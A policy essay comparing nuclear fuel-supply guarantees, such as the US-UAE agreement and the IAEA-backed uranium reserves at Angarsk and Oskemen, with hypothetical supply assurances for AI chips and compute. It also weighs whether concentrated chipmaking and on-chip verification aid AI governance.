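Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but it does not mention enrichment. Many governments say that the right plainly includes enrichment, while the United States has usually denied that the treaty creates a specific right to enrich. Either way, the treaty does not forbid enrichment under international inspection, so suppliers that want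 fewer enrichment plants have to persuade their clients not to build them.

Arms Control Today (2009) described an arrangement that the United States and others were promoting, in which a few countries would enrich uranium and the rest would get assurances of fuel. A client with one or two reactors gives up little by agreeing, because a VVER-1200 needs about 146,000 SWU a year and a plant that small would be very expensive for its output. Apart from prestige and the option of building a weapon, the main reason to want such a plant is fear that foreign suppliers will stop deliveries. A believable promise removes that fear but not the other two motives.

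The clearest written version is the 2009 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Article 7 bars the UAE from having enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). No U.S. partner had accepted such an obligation in this type of agreement before.

The American promise is much weaker. Article 4 commits the United States only to "endeavor" to do what it feasibly can to keep the UAE supplied with fuel. If one side seriously breaks Articles 5 to 10, Article 13 lets the other stop cooperating, demand its material back and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Because the fuel promise is in Article 4, Article 13 gives the UAE no remedy if the United States breaks it. Article 15 leaves disputes to negotiation unless both sides agree on another method.

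The UAE could accept these terms because it did not have to rely on them. In 2012 it signed fuel contracts with six companies, including Urenco, France's Areva and Rosatom's Tenex, for its four South Korean-designed reactors.

The American "gold standard" for nuclear cooperation agreements requires the partner to forgo enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Only two of the 26 agreements now in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet it, according to Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026). Saudi Arabia resisted these terms for over a decade and then got an agreement without them in July 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) says the deal opens a path for Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to as much as 20% uranium-235. That path depends on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment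 would be commercially viable, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). AGSI expects the agreement to enter into force later this month.

The Saudi deal may also lead to looser terms in the Emirati one. In 2009 the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If the United States breaks that promise, the UAE can ask for talks on amending the agreement. It would have a good argument for an amendment, though no right to one.

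### Two reserves of uranium

After Iran's secret enrichment plant was revealed, governments, companies and other organisations made a dozen proposals for assuring fuel supply. Two of them led to a physical stock of low-enriched uranium, stored as uranium hexafluoride.

| | Angarsk, Russia | Oskemen, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Uranium in it | About 81 tonnes | About 61 tonnes |
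| Would refuel one VVER-1200 for | About four years | About three years |
| Owner | Russia, until delivery | IAEA |
| Who pays for it | Russia | Donors, with $150 million for 20 years |
| Full since | Late 2010 | December 2019 |

The Kazakh bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the agency could raise another $100 million, according to Arms Control Today (2015). NucNet, a nuclear news agency, lists the United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and Kazakhstan among the donors. The UAE, which had renounced enrichment, also helped to pay for this alternative to it.

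The conditions for drawing on the two reserves are similar. For Angarsk, the country must have lost its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. For Oskemen, exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply, and the country must be unable to get uranium elsewhere. In both cases the IAEA must have concluded that the country has not diverted nuclear material, and its board must not be discussing any safeguards problem there. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also have all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. The recipient may use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel and may not enrich it further or reprocess it without the agency's consent. It pays the market price for uranium from Angarsk and the full cost of restocking for uranium from Oskemen, where the IAEA requires payment before the uranium leaves.

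The best part of the design is that the IAEA's director general decides whether to release the uranium. The director general does not need approval from the agency's board of governors, because the board includes states that might themselves have imposed the cut-off. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an early 2011 account from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this a key element of the Angarsk mechanism. Russia does not get a vote either. It has undertaken to issue the necessary licences promptly and to deliver the uranium to St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and passes it to the recipient almost at once.

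Still, the Angarsk uranium is in Russia, so for a Rosatom client afraid of Moscow, the guarantee depends on the country it is meant to protect against. Ukraine had the same problem with a related scheme, the enrichment centre on the same site. It bought a tenth of the centre, which entitled it to 60,000 SWU a year, roughly half of what one large reactor needs, but it could hardly have relied on that after 2022. The Kazakh bank has a milder form of the problem, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* describes a contract under which Tenex handles shipments across Russia. The main alternatives run through China or across the Caspian Sea.

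Both reserves also leave out fuel fabrication, the stage where clients are most exposed. Harvey (2010), in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, points out that the Russian proposal did not specify where the gas would be made into fuel. A VVER-1200 operator that lost its Russian assemblies could receive all 120 tonnes and still have no fuel it could load. The reserves protect against a shortage of enriched uranium, which several companies sell, but not against a shortage of assemblies that only Rosatom makes.

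Neither reserve appears to have supplied anyone. The Kazakh bank was still full in December 2022, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *IAEA establishes Low Enriched Uranium Bank in Kazakhstan* (2022). The reserves may work by making a cut-off pointless, but the market probably did more to prevent one. Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association found it hard to imagine a country needing the Angarsk stock, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*. The IAEA's board said that the market already assured supply and called the reserve a back-up. The stocks are also so small that Ukraine's 15 reactors would have used up both in about half a year.

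Other critics thought the arrangement was unequal. In November 2009 the board voted 23 to eight in favour of Angarsk, with three abstentions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly African, Asian and Latin American states, had already rejected attempts to discourage nuclear activities on the grounds of their supposed "sensitivity". Many of its members feared that a voluntary scheme would become a demand to give up enrichment. Harvey thinks they were right about the sponsors' motives, because the sponsoring states did want as few national enrichment plants as possible.

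That resistance changed the schemes. Russia had first planned to admit only countries without enrichment plants to its enrichment centre. Countries including Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine were unwilling to give up the right to enrich, and Russia removed the requirement shortly before signing. Countries that use either reserve also give up no rights, so the firm promise of restraint and the firmer promise of supply ended up in different documents. The UAE gave a firm promise of restraint in return for a weak promise of fuel, while countries that use the reserves get a firmer promise of uranium.

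### The same promises for compute

Suppose Malaysia and the United States wanted a similar agreement for AI chips and cloud services. The terms below are hypothetical and adapted from the nuclear texts, though several resemble existing laws, contracts or proposals.

The closest policy proposal is *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper urges the American AI Exports Program to offer buyers security for their data, resilience in a crisis, open-weight models and a role for local companies, but it does not propose a binding guarantee of supply.

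#### A closed list of reasons to stop

The licence would last five years, about the working life of the chips, and Washington could revoke it only for listed reasons, which might include passing chips to an embargoed buyer, letting such a buyer's military use them, or refusing inspection. A tariff dispute or a vote at the United Nations would not be grounds for revoking it.

The UAE agreement only partly provides this. The grounds in Article 13 all concern nuclear matters, but Article 2 makes cooperation subject to national laws and licence requirements, so the United States could still refuse to export fuel for other reasons. In 2007 Britain proposed a stronger "enrichment bond", under which supplier states would make a legally binding promise in advance to permit exports, with the IAEA as guarantor.

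American export licences normally last four years, but BIS may suspend or revoke one without notice. Congress has limited presidents' power to stop exports before. After President Carter's 1980 grain embargo on the Soviet Union angered American farmers, Congress passed a law protecting farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days, except in war or a declared national emergency. A similar law for chips would be a more believable promise than a minister's letter.

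The Saudi nuclear deal shows why the list matters. After the two governments signed it, President Trump insisted that it would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The agreement contains no such condition.

A closed list would not have prevented the suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June, because the government gave a security reason. Suppliers would only sign a list that includes security, and a government can usually stretch that term if it wants to.

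#### Notice before a cut-off

The 90 days in the UAE agreement would be too short for a ministry that rents its computing. If the ministry needs twelve months to move and has no stock, its exposed period is

12 months − notice period

so 90 days' notice would leave it exposed for nine months. A year's notice would cover the whole switch.

Suppliers have allowed very different amounts of time to adjust. BIS gave data centres 90 days to get licences under its November rule, and the United States gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with the International Criminal Court. Anthropic disabled its models within hours.

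A long notice period could give someone using rented chips to plan a cyberattack enough time to finish. The agreement could let the supplier suspend a user at once on evidence of misuse, but require a year's notice before it stopped serving the rest of the country. It could also hold chip deliveries at their previous rate during the notice period, so that the buyer couldn't build up a large stockpile.

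Another provision of the UAE agreement is worth copying. If one side commits a breach that was not deliberate and that it can fix, the other should try to give it time to do so. Under a similar rule for chips, a Malaysian data centre that discovered an embargoed customer behind a shell company could close the account and keep its chips.

#### Software and maintenance in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it when an agreed event happens. Businesses commonly use it for software, in case the supplier goes bankrupt. Here the third party would hold drivers, security keys, repair manuals and a stock of spare parts, and release them if the supplier stopped its service. SAP's agreement with Microsoft to keep government clouds running through a foreign shutdown order already provides part of this protection.

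During an embargo, an American company might break the law by letting the release go ahead. Washington would therefore have to authorise the release when it granted the licence, much as Russia agreed in advance to license deliveries from Angarsk.

Model weights are harder to deposit, because a developer would be reluctant to leave a copy of its best model with anyone, and a model with strong hacking abilities would be dangerous to release during a political quarrel. An older model would be safer to deposit and good enough for most office work. CNAS suggests a simpler option: the programme could offer American open-weight models, after thorough evaluation for dangerous capabilities, and buyers could keep their own copies from the start. CNAS also reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat from open weights, so buyers may not be able to count on Chinese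 developers for new open-weight models.

#### A shared reserve of compute

A reserve of chips would lose its value if it sat idle, so members would have to rent it out and agree to give up their share when another member was cut off.

A reserve of 2,000 accelerators could run the essential work of 20 ministries like the one in the earlier example. At the prices assumed there, the accelerators would cost $80 million, or $16 million a year over five years, plus $18 million a year for electricity and technicians. Renting them out full-time at $3 an hour each would bring in about $53 million a year, so the reserve would cover its costs if customers used it about 65% of the time.

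The closest proposal to an international reserve of computing capacity is the EU's planned federation, in which public bodies could share capacity, but it is voluntary and does not cover political cut-offs. An international reserve could copy the conditions of the IAEA's fuel bank almost word for word, and its director could release capacity without asking any government. It would need sites in at least two countries. CNAS notes that Iranian strikes this year knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in its UAE region, and that Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of back-ups abroad.

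Washington would still have to cooperate, because the foreign direct product rule applies to American-designed chips wherever they are. It would have to license the reserve in advance to serve any eligible country, including one it had just sanctioned. Getting that through Congress would be difficult. But the benefit might be larger than in the nuclear case, because a ministry that rents its computing has no stock to draw on.

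#### Arbitration

Article 15 of the UAE agreement shows how reluctant governments are to accept outside judges in such matters. A compute agreement could limit a panel to deciding whether the reason for the cut-off was on the list, and require a decision within the notice period. The panel could not force the United States to keep supplying, but it could order compensation and the release of the escrow.

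Money is a weak remedy for a country without computing, but it helps. In 2024 a tribunal awarded the German energy company Uniper more than €13 billion for Russian gas that Gazprom had not delivered, and let it end its contracts. Uniper got no gas from the ruling and the money may be hard to collect, but it could then buy elsewhere without fear of a claim for breach.

#### What each side would get

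All five terms would weaken a supplier's threats. Notice, escrow and a reserve reduce the buyer's loss from a cut-off. The closed list and arbitration make a cut-off less likely, because the supplier would have to pay for any cut-off it could not justify.

A supplier that accepted all this would give up leverage, and the simplest reason to do so is sales. UNIDIR reports that Russia's nuclear industry welcomed the Angarsk scheme because assured supply made nuclear power more attractive to newcomers, and Russia paid the whole cost. CNAS makes a similar case to Washington, warning that buyers may otherwise turn to more accommodating sellers.

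The supplier could also ask clients for restraint, but a promise not to make advanced chips would achieve little, since hardly any client could make them. Promises to report very large training runs, accept inspections and keep chips away from embargoed users would be more useful. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari describes a similar proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

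### Does spreading supply make AI harder to control?

People who worry about dangerous uses of AI have a reason to favor a concentrated chip industry. If nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies, a few governments can keep the chips from terrorist groups or hostile armies and require the makers to build in ways of checking how customers use them. Each new chipmaker in another country adds another government that has to agree. Britain argued similarly in 2007 that having fewer enrichment plants, under more multinational control, would reduce the risk of proliferation.

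Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms describes one design in which a chip carries thousands of small security blocks, each holding an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough use, and warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

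The objection is strong against rules that create new suppliers, such as subsidies for a European chip plant or China's orders to buy domestic chips. It is much weaker against promises, because a notice period or a shared reserve does not create a new chipmaker, and the nuclear fuel reserves were meant to limit the number of enrichers. Promises do slow the supplier's reaction to a country that turns dangerous, which is why the exception for misuse matters.

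Verification could also add to the supplier's power, because whoever renews the licence for a metered chip can also refuse to renew it. If the American government renews the licences, a country that accepts the meters becomes easier to cut off, and so has good reason to look for chips without them. Verification would not add to the supplier's power in this way if an international body renewed the licences and had to do so for every country that kept to the rules. The IAEA's director general has a similar role in deciding who may draw on uranium stored in Russia.

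Those who want to spread supply reply that an unreliable supplier loses its monopoly anyway, and with it both customers and control. Brazil went to West Germany for enrichment technology after American fuel supplies became doubtful, and Indian officials cited the interruption at Tarapur for years. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, by the American law firm Steptoe, quotes a Saudi commentator close to the court who warned in July that the kingdom could work with China if the United States pushed too hard.

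The history only partly supports this. The enrichment programmes that began in the 1970s and Huawei's AI chips had other origins, so unreliable supply seems to have strengthened such programmes more often than it started them. The UAE, which had several fuel suppliers and a promise from Washington, has so far kept its policy of not enriching uranium, but it announced that policy before it signed any agreement.

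Better evidence may come from South-East Asia. Since 19 November Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have needed American licences for advanced chips, while Vietnam and the Philippines were not added to the list. If the first four buy many more Chinese chips than the other two over the next few years, or spend much more on their own designs, that would support the view that restriction spreads capacity. The comparison is imperfect, because BIS chose the four for their risk of diversion and they started with far more data centres. Their purchases would be better evidence than their ministers' statements, because ministers can threaten to turn to China without intending to do so.

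It also matters whether built-in verification arrives before independent chipmakers gain a large share of exports. Ansari cites estimates that verification meters built into chips could be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034 if work began now. If Chinese or other independent makers are by then exporting a large share of the world's AI chips without such meters, concentration will have ended before anyone could use it for verification, and the countries that put up with dependence will have got little safety in return. If those makers still supply only a few per cent, as Huawei does today, the case for keeping the chain concentrated will be much stronger, provided that somebody has built the meters.
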